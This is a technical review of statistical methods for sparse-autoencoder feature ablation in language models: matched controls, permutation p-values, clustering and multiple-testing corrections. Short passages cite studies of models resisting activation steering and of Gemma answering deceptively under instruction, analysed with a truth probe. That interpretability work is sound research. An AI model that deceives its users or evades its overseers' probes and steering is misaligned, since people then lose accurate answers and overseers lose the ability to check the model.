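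In the two Pythia-160M configurations, the test supported 40% of the selected features and none of their controls. If the test missed real effects as often as it missed gradient directions, the true share would be about 0.40/0.90, or 45%. But a sparse feature that makes a small contribution on a few dozen tokens is harder to detect than a gradient direction, because the researchers chose the gradient directions for their influence on the logit under test and estimated them on the text used for the ablations. The detection rate is also somewhat circular, because the researchers used the same score to decide where the positive control was valid and to measure how often the test detected it.

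A better positive control would have a known effect of about the size that matters. For instance, a researcher could subtract a fraction of the gradient direction at only as many target positions as the feature fires on, and lower the fraction until the test stops detecting the effect. If a feature then failed the test, the researcher could put an upper limit on its effect.

### Activating silent features

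The researchers also ran the opposite intervention, adding each feature where it is normally inactive to test whether this helped the model predict the concept. This test supported 65% of the 405 features, made up of 162 of the 183 that ablation had supported and 100 of the 222 that it had not. Neither intervention supported the remaining 122 features (30%).

Like Anthropic's steering test, adding a feature shows what its direction can do, but not whether the model relies on it. The 100 features that passed only the activation test may have had backups that took over after their removal, or they may have fired on too few target tokens for the ablation to have a measurable effect. The 21 that passed only the ablation test are harder to explain, but perhaps they help only in the contexts where they normally fire.

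The activation test was not in the original plan and had no matched controls, so there is no control result to compare with the 65%. Controls would have been more informative here than in the ablation test, because an added vector has its full length even where the control feature is inactive.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, do include such controls in a small case study. They took two features from a dictionary for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "his". Their decoder directions are similar (cosine similarity 0.74). Zhang and Wang added each direction, at a fixed length, to the last position of 18 unfinished phrases such as "The committee's primary", on which neither feature fires. The logit of "aim" as the next word rose by 0.56 with one direction and 0.61 with the other.

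For each of the two features, they picked a control whose direction was nearly perpendicular to it. Subject to that limit, the control had to minimise

[log(1 + control's firings) − log(1 + feature's firings)]² + [log(control's decoder length) − log(feature's decoder length)]²

The selected pair raised the logit by an average of 0.47 more than the controls did, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.60. Position and edit size are the same for every direction, so the advantage must come from the direction itself. However, Zhang and Wang found the word "aim" by exploring and wrote the prompts afterwards. The case therefore shows that the two directions can have similar effects, but they may do unusually well on "aim".

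### How to make and check a match

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* says that a specification file fixes the rule for matching controls to features by firing rate, but it does not state how far the rates may differ or check how well the groups matched. The rule must exclude some candidates, because four features had no eligible control.

Zhang and Wang report both in another part of their paper. They compare how interpretable different features are, using a language model as the judge. One model writes an explanation of a feature, and the judge uses it to rank three passages by how strongly the feature fires on them. The score is the share of rankings that are exactly right. They found lower scores for the most dominant quarter of features, those with the largest average share of the total activation. Dominant features also tend to fire more often, so firing rate might have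 explained the difference.

To check, they ranked the active features in each autoencoder by firing rate. They then paired each dominant feature with the ordinary feature closest in rank that had not already been paired. A *caliper* sets the largest difference in rank allowed within a pair. With a caliper of 0.05, a dominant feature at the 90th percentile can pair only with an ordinary feature between the 85th and 95th, and it drops out of the comparison if none is available.

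They then checked the balance between the groups with the standardised mean difference:

(mean firing rate of the features − mean firing rate of the controls) / standard deviation of the firing rate

The standard deviation is usually pooled across the two groups. A value of zero means the two groups have equal averages, and values below 0.1 are acceptable by a common rule of thumb.

| Caliper | Dominant features kept | Standardised difference in firing rate | Difference in score (percentage points, 95% interval) |
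|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | all | 0.715 | −1.59 (−2.30 to −0.89) |
| 0.20 | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 (−2.85 to −1.16) |
| 0.10 | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| 0.05 | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 (−3.67 to −1.24) |

The loosest caliper leaves a noticeable imbalance in firing rate, while the strictest removes nearly all of it but loses 45% of the dominant features. The lost features are probably those that fire most, since the fewest ordinary features have similar firing rates, so the strict comparison provides little evidence about them. The difference in score gets slightly larger as the match gets closer, so firing rate doesn't explain it. The intervals overlap heavily, so the increase may be noise or come from the change in which features remain.

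Features with similar percentile ranks can have very different firing rates. If the 94th-percentile feature in a dictionary fires on 5% of tokens and the 99th-percentile feature fires on 30%, a percentile-rank caliper of 0.05 allows the pair. This is a poor match for an ablation study, because if both features have the same effect each time they fire, the second has six times the average effect of the first. A caliper on the logarithm of the firing rate directly limits the ratio between the two rates. Checking that the two distributions have similar shapes is also worthwhile, because the standardised difference compares only averages.

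Reweighting is an alternative to pairing. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) compares autoencoders of different sizes by how reliably their features fire on text similar to the examples that define them. It weights features so that the distribution of firing rates is the same across sizes. Its main result, that larger dictionaries have less reliable features, still holds after this reweighting. Reweighting can keep every feature, but if one group has few features at some firing rate, those few get very large weights and the result depends on them.

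All these methods depend on the text used to measure firing rates. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies cases in which Llama-3.3-70B, which is much larger than Pythia, corrects itself while researchers steer its activations. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction made self-correction less frequent. As controls, the researchers drew three random sets of 26 features with matching firing rates and mean activations, and replayed the same prompts with the same random seeds. Ablating the random sets did not reduce self-correction; if anything, self-correction increased slightly.

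This is good evidence that removing any 26 active features would not have had the same effect. But the researchers measured the firing rates on unsteered text, and self-correction is a response to steering. If the selected features fire much more often than the controls under steering, the two sets are not rate-matched on the text where self-correction occurs. On-target firing raises the same problem in the Pythia experiment. Measuring firing rates on the steered text would show whether the problem arises here.

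### Groups of features with different histories

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven points in the models' training and traced features from one point to the next. About 50 features in each model, which they call carriers, kept a stable firing pattern through most of training. Stecher and colleagues argue that the model depends on carriers more than on other features.

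They tested this by ablating all the carriers at once, across four layers. One comparison group consisted of "roots", broad features whose firing patterns contain those of at least ten narrower ones, but which had not persisted in the same way. The other consisted of "leaves", which contain no narrower features. Stecher and colleagues matched the leaves to the carriers by layer and firing rate, and expected them to give a baseline near zero. The table shows the rise in loss in nats, with 95% intervals:

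| Ablated group | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Rate-matched leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model the leaves behave as expected, with an effect that is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Stecher and colleagues describe the gap between carriers and leaves as about 91-fold, but a ratio with such a denominator has little meaning. In the larger model the carriers' effect is only about twice that of the leaves. The carriers have the largest effect in both models, but the leaves rank below the roots in the smaller model and above them in the larger one. The paper calls the larger model's result a replication, which is true of the carriers' rank but not of the leaves' near-zero effect.

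We can't tell whether an imperfect match contributed, because the paper reports neither a caliper nor the firing rates after matching. In Pythia-410M the median root fires on 4.8% of tokens and the median leaf on 0.9%, so leaves that match broad carriers must be unusually active for leaves. The paper also matched the roots on layer and type but not explicitly on firing rate, so firing rate might explain the gap between carriers and roots. The form of ablation is unclear too, because the paper describes it in one place as setting the features to zero and in another as replacing them with their average.

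We can also infer little about individual carriers from the group results. In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 51 carriers respond mostly to things like broken characters and text fragments, or have no clear meaning. Ablating those 19 worsened the model's predictions by 0.91 nats (interval 0.06 to 2.55), while ablating the 32 with clearer meanings worsened them by 0.001 nats (interval −0.31 to 0.17). The 51 could therefore matter as a group even if most of them have little effect.

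Stecher and colleagues report that ablating features one at a time shows no difference between roots, leaves and the features in between. Their appendix describes this as a comparison among the carriers, sorted into three groups by position in the hierarchy, not between carriers and rate-matched controls. With about 17 carriers per group in the smaller model, their test would reach significance only if two cumulative distributions differed by nearly 0.5 at some point. The result is too weak to show that single carriers are no more important than other features.

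### Effects that shrink under matching

It is hard to find a published case in which a feature's apparent effect disappeared against rate-matched controls. The closest results come from matching on something other than firing rate. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) studies a model of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Filtering out alpha waves, a common brain rhythm, changed the features' firing rates 7.33 times as much as a sham filter did, on average over 27 configurations. The alpha filter also distorted the signal more, so this ratio does not show by itself that the features represent alpha waves. When the researchers matched the two filters on distortion, the average ratio fell to 1.42, and the ratio was no longer above one in eight configurations.

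Even that remainder depends on how distortion is measured. When the original effects are divided by the spectral energy that each filter removed, the alpha filter looks less effective than the sham, with an average ratio of 0.28 and none of the 27 configurations above one. The study also measures changes over the whole dictionary, so it doesn't test whether any single feature represents alpha waves.

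The lack of a similar reversal for firing rate is not very reassuring. Few studies have used rate-matched controls, and those that find no effect may go unpublished. The Pythia experiment also suggests that when researchers choose a feature because it fires on a target, but choose its control only by overall firing rate, the control will usually not fire on the target, so it will seldom have enough effect there to cast doubt on the claim.

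## In-context-learning features, tested against twenty matched sets

The Pythia experiment gave each feature three controls and counted how many passed a fixed threshold. With more controls, a researcher can rank the damage from ablating the selected features against the damage from ablating the controls. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) had enough controls for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They looked for features that fire consistently during in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They then ablated these features as a set and did the same with 20 matched sets. The selected sets did far more damage, but the paper's p-values don't test that difference.

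### Four tasks and three autoencoders

Hoang and colleagues took features from Gemma-2-2B's activations after layer 12, using three autoencoders with about 65,000 features each. One uses the ReLU design and another the TopK design, both described earlier. The third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, selects the strongest features across a batch of tokens and learns nested dictionaries of increasing size.

There are four in-context tasks:

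- **Sequence copying:** a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
- **Word content:** the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words, and the model must find a group among distractors and give its label.
- **PrOntoQA:** the model completes rules about made-up categories, such as which group every "storpist" belongs to.
- **Translation:** the model translates a word after seeing several examples.

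Each task has 50,000 prompts, in 1,000 families of 50. The prompts in a family share a template, a set of examples or a mapping. Hoang and colleagues kept only prompts that Gemma answered correctly, so accuracy before ablation is 100%.

The selection rule picks every feature that fires at the last token of at least 90% of all prompts and, in at least 90% of families, at the last token of at least 90% of the family's prompts. The rule doesn't use the effects of ablation, so it avoids the circularity of the Mamba study. But it doesn't require the feature to be inactive elsewhere, so a feature that fires on nearly every token of any text would qualify.

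The rule selected between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and autoencoder. Some features recur across tasks. In the TopK dictionary, four of the five copying features are also among the nine word-content features, an overlap of 0.40 (shared features divided by all features in either set).

### The selected sets against the matched sets

Hoang and colleagues ablated all the features of a set together, at the last token only, and kept the reconstruction error in place. Each of the 20 control sets has the same number of features, chosen for similar activation frequency and average strength. The table gives the accuracy after ablation, with the standard deviation across control sets:

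| Autoencoder | Task | Features | Selected set (%) | Matched sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Copying | 5 | 95.7 | 98.3 ± 0.4 |
| ReLU | Word content | 25 | 76.5 | 93.4 ± 4.0 |
| ReLU | PrOntoQA | 78 | 71.3 | 94.4 ± 1.4 |
| ReLU | Translation | 27 | 89.9 | 98.7 ± 0.5 |
| TopK | Copying | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 ± 1.1 |
| TopK | Word content | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 ± 4.0 |
| TopK | PrOntoQA | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 ± 1.8 |
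| TopK | Translation | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 ± 0.6 |
| Matryoshka | Copying | 4 | 64.3 | 95.8 ± 2.1 |
| Matryoshka | Word content | 14 | 19.9 | 94.7 ± 1.0 |
| Matryoshka | PrOntoQA | 20 | 17.9 | 92.1 ± 4.6 |
| Matryoshka | Translation | 16 | 66.0 | 97.5 ± 2.4 |

Ablating nine TopK features reduces word-content accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine matched features leaves it at 93.6% on average. The difference is large in most rows but only 2.6 percentage points for copying with the ReLU autoencoder.

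Hoang and colleagues conclude that the selected features make a "specific causal contribution" to the tasks. The experiment compares these features with other features, but it doesn't compare their effect on the tasks with their effect on other behaviour, so it measures T in the selectivity contrast but not E. A feature that helps the model answer any question at the end of any prompt could produce the same results.

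### What the reported p-values test

The paper gives p < 10⁻³⁰⁰ for all twelve selected sets. These values come from a one-sided exact McNemar test, which compares the number of prompts that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. Under its null hypothesis, a change is equally likely in either direction. Every prompt started out right, so every change is from right to wrong, and with n changes

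p = (1/2)ⁿ

If the test used all 50,000 prompts, the nine TopK features changed 40,800 answers, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹²²⁸². But the average matched set changed 3,200 answers, which would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁶³ on the same test. Any set that reduces accuracy by at least two percentage points has a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, and the average matched set reduces accuracy by that much in nine of the twelve rows. The null hypothesis was also impossible, because dropping the prompts that Gemma got wrong left no answers that could improve.

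A second column of p-values comes from a one-sample t-test on the 20 control accuracies. The paper doesn't state its null hypothesis, but the reported numbers fit a comparison with 100%. For the TopK word-content controls, that comparison gives

t = (100 − 93.6) / (4.0 / √20) = 7.2

and a p-value close to the reported 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. Comparing the controls with the selected set's 18.4% would give t = 84 and a far smaller p-value. The first test therefore shows that ablating the selected set changes accuracy, and the second that ablating matched sets changes it too. Neither tests whether the selected set changes it more.

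### A p-value from the control sets

The 20 control accuracies can serve as a *reference distribution*, a picture of what ablating this many similar features usually does. Suppose the selected set were no different from the others, as if someone had drawn 21 sets in the same way and called one of them "selected" at random. It would then be equally likely to take any rank from most to least damaging. If b of the R control sets do at least as much damage as the selected one, the probability of a rank that high is

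p = (1 + b) / (R + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive this formula for randomisation tests in genetics, where many researchers had used b/R instead. With 20 controls, b/R is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. Under the null hypothesis this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, so a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has almost twice that.

Hoang and colleagues report only the mean and standard deviation of the control accuracies, but these determine b in nearly every row. None of 20 numbers can be more than 19/√20 = 4.25 standard deviations from their mean, and one reaches that limit only when the other 19 are equal. In eleven rows the selected set is further than that below the control mean, so no control set can have matched it, and b = 0. In the remaining row, word content with the ReLU autoencoder, the selected set is 4.2 standard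 deviations below the mean, and b could be 1 only if one control set scored about 76.4% and the other 19 had almost identical accuracies.

The p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, in at least eleven rows. It is the same for the 4.3-point drop in copying and the 82.1-point drop in PrOntoQA, because 20 controls can't give a smaller value. More draws lower this limit. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares the largest difference in activation between two groups of texts with the largest differences after 200 random relabellings. None of the relabelled differences reached the observed one, so the p-value is 1/201, just under 0.005. Correcting for thousands of tests requires many more draws.

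Assuming that the accuracies of the same 20 controls follow a normal distribution would give a smaller p-value. For the nine TopK features it would be about 10⁻¹³, but that figure depends on the shape of the distribution 18 standard deviations from its mean, which 20 values are too few to determine. The size of the gap and the agreement across rows are better evidence for the result, although the twelve rows are not fully independent, because they share one model and the three autoencoders share each task's prompts.

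### Prompts, tokens and sets as units

More prompts would make the estimate of each set's accuracy more precise, but they wouldn't lower the limit of 1/21, because the comparison would still have one selected set and 20 controls. With 50,000 independent prompts, an accuracy of 93.6% has a standard error of 0.11 percentage points. Even if the 50 prompts in a family carried only as much information as one independent prompt, the standard error would be 0.77 points. The standard deviation between the matched sets is 4.0 points, so most of the spread must come from which features they contain.

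For the narrower claim that ablation reduces accuracy, prompts can be the unit of analysis, but prompts in the same family are not independent. If the model fails on one prompt after the ablation, it will often fail on others with the same examples. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction from survey sampling, the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

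Here n̄ is the average number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by DEFF gives the effective sample size. With 50 prompts per family and ρ = 0.2, DEFF is 10.8, so 50,000 prompts carry about as much information as 4,600 independent ones.

The same applies to tokens in one text, which share a topic and a style. Even a tiny correlation matters when texts are long. For 100 texts of 512 tokens each and ρ = 0.01, DEFF is 6.1, so the 51,200 tokens provide about as much information as 8,400 independent ones.

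A simple remedy is to average within each family and compute the standard error across families. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does something similar, treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers generated from them as one cluster. In one of its prompt sets, this reduces 195 identifiers to 75 clusters. Families can also resemble each other. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looks for clusters of prompts with similar embeddings and warns that near-duplicates make a sample look larger than it is. In the translation task, families with the same language pair may be correlated.

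This doesn't undermine the finding that accuracy fell, but it makes the p-value's exponent meaningless. If each of the 1,000 families counted once, the smallest p-value this kind of test could give would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰¹, and accuracy would have to fall in every family to reach it.

### How comparable the matched sets are

The formula for p assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the selected set could have been any of the 21. A reference that seems sensible can violate an assumption like this. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, discuss "balanced" permutations, a restricted way of shuffling data labels that several studies had used. These permutations produce too many false positives because the set of allowed shuffles lacks the mathematical structure the test requires.

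Matched feature sets raise a similar concern, because one rule picked the selected features and another picked the controls. The paper doesn't state how close the matches had to be or which text was used to make them. If Hoang and colleagues measured frequency at the last token of the task prompts, some close matches were impossible. Any feature that fires on 99% of those prompts meets the selection rule, so no unselected feature could match its frequency. If they measured frequency on other text, a control could match and still be inactive at the last token, where the features are ablated. Ablating the matched sets reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 7.9 points on average, so the controls weren't all inactive there.

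Matching features one at a time also doesn't match the size of the joint edit, which depends on the angles between the decoder directions. If nine features each have an activation of 10, ablating them together removes a vector of length 30 if their directions are perpendicular, or 55 if each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3. Features that all fire at the end of a prompt may well have more closely aligned directions than their controls.

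Zhang and Wang warn that their frequency-matched controls may also differ from the tested features in syntactic, positional or semantic content. A control set of features that also fire mainly at the end of prompts, but not during these tasks, would help separate in-context learning from answering in general.

### Controls matched only in number

Even a fairly good control has these problems. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) use a weaker one, random sets matched only on the number of features. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false, and studied a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. Their "shared" features rank highly both in alignment with the probe and in how sensitive the model's answer is to them, as estimated from gradients.

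Ablating 16 shared features flipped 12.1% of answers, while ablating 16 random ones flipped 0.8%. The random ablation barely changed the model's output distribution. As in the Mamba study, most of the random features were probably inactive, so the gap could come from the difference in activity alone.

Tiwari and colleagues' comparison with probe-aligned features is more informative. Ablating the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped only 6.1% of answers, although it removed 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set. Edit size therefore can't explain the shared set's advantage over these features. When they ranked features on half of the data and ablated them on the other half, ablating the shared set flipped 12.2% of answers, and ablating a set of probe-aligned features outside it flipped 8.5%. The shared set still had an advantage, but it was much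 smaller than its advantage over random features, whose ablation flipped 1.0%.

### From a set to its members

Hoang and colleagues say their result doesn't show that every selected feature is necessary. One or two of the nine TopK features might account for the whole drop, while the others merely fire at the same time. Or the features might be redundant, so that ablating any one of them alone has little effect. We can't tell which is the case by dividing the 81.6-point drop by nine.

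Features in the same set can have opposing effects. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated their shared features cumulatively, starting with the most important, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features. It then fell to 10% once they had removed all 126, because the last 30 features pushed the answer the other way.

In another part of their study, Hoang and colleagues ablated features one at a time to test whether each feature changes the logits in the same direction in different contexts. They could classify the pattern for only 80 of the 239 selections, and in 74 of those the effects were diffuse or had no clear low-dimensional structure. These results don't show which features the tasks need, since an effect can matter for accuracy without having a consistent direction.

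With a set of nine features, a researcher could ablate each feature alone, then ablate the other eight, and measure how accuracy changes in both cases. Testing all 511 non-empty subsets is also feasible. To claim that one feature is special, the researcher would have to compare it with single features that fire equally often at the last token of the same prompts.

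## Testing 24,576 features at once: Bonferroni and Holm corrections

Hoang and colleagues picked a few features by a fixed rule and tested them as a set. Many studies instead test every feature in a dictionary and report the ones that stand out. With thousands of tests, some features will stand out by chance, so each one needs stronger evidence. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, applied this stricter standard to 24,576 features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Their leading feature passed the corrected test easily, but it was little more than a marker for one word in the prompts.

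### An audit of GPT-2 Small's mistakes

The task is indirect object identification. A prompt names two people and describes one of them giving something to the other, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 such prompts from four templates, with 29 first names, eight places and eight objects. GPT-2 Small got 239 of them right.

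For each prompt, they took the activation of every autoencoder feature at layer 8, averaged over the last three tokens. Each feature therefore had 61 values from failed prompts and 239 from successful ones. They compared the two groups with Welch's t-test:

t = (mean on failed prompts − mean on successful prompts) / √(s₁²/61 + s₂²/239)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's version doesn't assume that they are equal. For feature 17,491 the means were 10.28 and 0.18, and t was 11.4. Moghadasi and Ghaderi converted t to a p-value using 60 degrees of freedom, a cautious choice that is one less than the size of the smaller group.

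### The Bonferroni correction

When a feature has no relation to failure, a valid test still gives p < 0.05 about 5% of the time. With ten independent tests of such features, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 24,576 such tests, the expected number of false positives is 24,576 × 0.05, or about 1,229.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set of tests. To keep it at or below α, the Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with α/m, where m is the number of tests. The proof needs only the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, then

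P(at least one false positive) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

For ten tests and α = 0.05, a p-value must be at most 0.005 to be significant. For 24,576 tests, the limit is about 0.000002. In the GPT-2 audit, this means |t| must exceed about 5.3, compared with 2.0 for a single test.

The Bonferroni correction is valid under any form of dependence between tests, because the union bound doesn't require independence (*The Tangled Web They Weave*, 2026). This is useful for dictionaries, where many features fire together and researchers usually test them on the same prompts. Dependence only affects how conservative the correction is. At a threshold of 0.005, ten independent tests have a 4.9% chance of at least one false positive, while ten tests that always agree have a 0.5% chance. In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) simulated eight measurements with a correlation of 0.95 and found a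 family-wise error rate of about 1.3%.

### Holm's version

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many effects. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the procedure stops, and that test and all later ones count as not significant. With ten tests, the start of the list might look like this:

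| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.05/10 = 0.0050 | significant |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.05/9 = 0.0056 | significant |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.05/8 = 0.0063 | significant |
| 4 | 0.0200 | 0.05/7 = 0.0071 | stop |

Bonferroni would accept only the first.

Holm's looser thresholds still keep the probability of any false positive at or below α. When the procedure first rejects a true null, all m₀ true nulls are still on the list, because every earlier rejection was correct. The threshold at that point is at most α/m₀, so a false positive requires at least one true null to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

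Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Holm's correction, and 146 features passed. The threshold for the 147th p-value was 0.05/24,430, only 0.6% looser than Bonferroni's, so the choice between the two made almost no difference. When there are many tests, Holm's correction is noticeably looser than Bonferroni's only if a substantial share of the tests are significant.

They preferred Holm to methods that limit the false discovery rate because they planned to compare every significant feature with its description on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and they cared more about avoiding false positives than about making many discoveries. This is sensible, since a plausible label can make a chance result look like a mechanism, but Holm protects only against chance results.

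Combining Welch's test with a strict threshold also favours features that fire often. Suppose a feature fires with equal strength on ten of the 61 failed prompts and on none of the others. If firing had nothing to do with failure, the probability of all ten firings falling on failed prompts would be about 6 in 100 million, well below the corrected threshold. But Welch's t is only 3.4, with a p-value of about 0.001, because the feature is silent on most failed prompts and so its standard deviation is large relative to its mean. It would have to fire on at least 20 failed prompts to pass. An exact test on the number of firings would be less biased against rare features.

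### The leading feature and the word "keys"

Neuronpedia describes feature 17,491 as responding to cryptographic keys. One of the eight objects in the prompts was "the keys". GPT-2 Small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object and on 19 of the other 255. The feature was active on 42 failed prompts and three successful ones, the same split as for the "keys" prompts.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that the model was confusing door keys with cryptographic keys, and that this interfered with finding the right name. To test this, they ablated the feature at every token of the 45 prompts. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% that the model achieved on the other prompts. Instead, it fell from 6.7% (three correct answers) to 4.4% (two).

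This was a necessity test for a mistake, and the model made the mistake just as often with the feature ablated. The paper calls the feature "not a sufficient cause", but ablation doesn't test sufficiency, which would require adding the feature to prompts that the model gets right. The result also doesn't rule out a weaker role. Several features might cause the failures together, the damage might happen before layer 8, or the ablation might have shifted the logits without changing the answers.

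Two further checks support the same conclusion. A classifier that predicted failure from this feature alone had an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.838 for checking whether the prompt contains "keys". AUC is the probability that a random failed prompt gets a higher score than a random successful one. The top 100 features together reached 0.927, no better than the 0.929 from the raw activations, even though Moghadasi and Ghaderi appear to have ranked the features on all 300 prompts, including those they used to score the classifier.

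They also repeated the audit on newly generated prompts. Across five sets, including the original, the failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75% and 93%, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original set. The features that replaced it had ranked second, third and fifth in the original set, with almost the same effect size. The correction had given good evidence that these features differ between failed and successful prompts, but no evidence that the top-ranked feature was more important than the next few.

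Without the "keys" prompts, only five features were significant. Part of that drop came from lower statistical power, because only 19 failures remained and the threshold for t rose from about 5.3 to 6.9. But the largest effect size (the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation) also fell, from 2.93 to 1.40. A smaller sample would not usually make the largest effect smaller, so most of the original signal probably came from the word "keys".

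### A corrected necessity test for ten features

The audit corrected its search for correlations and then ablated a single feature. A researcher who wants to claim necessity for several features has to correct the ablation tests as well. With ten candidates and a family-wise error rate of 5%, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose the ten features, the target behaviour and the measure of damage on one body of text.
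2. For each feature, draw control features that match it in firing rate (overall and on the target tokens) and in edit size.
3. On new text, ablate the feature and each of its R controls separately, and count the number b of controls that do at least as much damage as the feature.
4. Compute p = (1 + b)/(R + 1), and call the feature necessary in this sense only if p ≤ 0.005.

With R control draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), so each feature needs at least 199 draws to reach the 0.005 threshold. With 199, a feature passes only if it does more damage than every control, so one control that happens to support the same behaviour can make it fail. With 999, a feature can still pass if up to four controls do at least as much damage. If the ten features don't share controls, 199 draws each means 1,990 control ablations.

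Holm's correction helps less than usual here because 199 draws give p-values in multiples of 0.005. Its threshold doesn't reach 0.01 until the sixth feature on the list, so each of the first five still has to beat all its controls.

In general, a family of m tests needs 20m − 1 controls per feature at α = 0.05, which rules out the method for whole dictionaries. For 24,576 tests, each feature would need about twenty times as many controls as the dictionary has features. Even the 405 tests in the Pythia experiment would need 8,099 controls per feature, and the dictionaries there held 6,144 or 8,192 features, few of which would match. Researchers can draw more *sets* of features than there are features, but for single features they must either test fewer candidates or assume a shape for the distribution of control effects.

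### The cost in power

Tests with a stricter threshold also miss more real effects. Suppose a feature's true effect is three standard errors from zero and the estimate follows a normal distribution. A single two-sided test at 0.05 detects the effect if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens about 85% of the time. With ten tests, the cutoff rises to 2.81 standard errors and power falls to 58%.

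| Tests | Threshold for p | Standard errors needed | Power | Data needed to restore 85% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 85% | 1 × |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.81 | 58% | 1.6 × |
| 405 | 0.00012 | 3.84 | 20% | 2.6 × |
| 24,576 | 0.000002 | 4.75 | 4% | 3.7 × |

The last row seems to support the common objection that Bonferroni is too strict, since a researcher testing a whole dictionary would miss 24 of every 25 features with an effect of this size.

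One reply is that the amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Going from ten tests to 24,576 multiplies the number of tests by about 2,500, but the last column shows that the data needed rises only from 1.6 to 3.7 times that of a single test. Text is usually easy to get, so a researcher can often collect this much. Extra text makes each effect more precise, but it doesn't supply more matched controls. Where effects are large, a stricter threshold also makes little difference. *The Tangled Web They Weave*, which describes neural representations with structures called directed simplicial complexes, got the same structures at error rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1% in all eight of its cases.

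Schultzberg defends Bonferroni with data from online experiments at Spotify. Without correction, 32.3% of 1,840 comparisons of a change with a control would have led the company to adopt the change, compared with 27.7% under Holm's correction and 23.1% under Bonferroni's. He accepts the lower figure partly because Bonferroni gives simple confidence intervals for every measurement. But his argument is about small families of tests, with a median of two measurements that could justify adopting the change. He concedes that the correction becomes restrictive at eight or more, and advises testing fewer things in that case.

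That advice suits a researcher with ten candidate features better than one exploring a dictionary. Schultzberg says that false-discovery-rate methods were developed for genomics, where researchers test thousands of hypotheses and expect many real effects. Searching a dictionary seems closer to that situation. But if the researcher wants to name one feature and build an explanation on it, a single false positive could undermine the explanation, so the stricter standard is easier to defend.

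Low power also limits what a negative result can show. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own negative controls. Correcting these controls along with the other tests makes a positive result harder to get, but a control that fails to reach significance may still have an effect. The same is true of a feature that fails a corrected necessity test.

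### The 405 Pythia features

The threshold of 1.96 in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* amounts to a one-sided test at 2.5%, which about ten of the 405 features would pass even if none had a specific effect. Limiting the chance of even one false positive to 5% means testing each feature at 0.05/405, or 0.00012, and the one-sided threshold becomes 3.67. (The figure of about 3.8 given earlier keeps the whole family at the original 2.5%.)

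A claim about one particular feature needs this correction. A statistic of 2.5 would be too weak to support it, because a family of 405 tests would often produce a value that large by chance. The claim that many concept features have specific effects doesn't need the correction, since 183 passed.

### What belongs to the family

The family of tests to correct for should include every test that could have led to the claim, including those that the paper doesn't report. If a researcher ablates ten features in each of twelve layers, at three token positions and with two forms of ablation, that makes 720 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/720, or about 0.00007. Reporting the best result from five sets of prompts multiplies the count by five, but averaging over the sets doesn't, because it gives a single result for each test.

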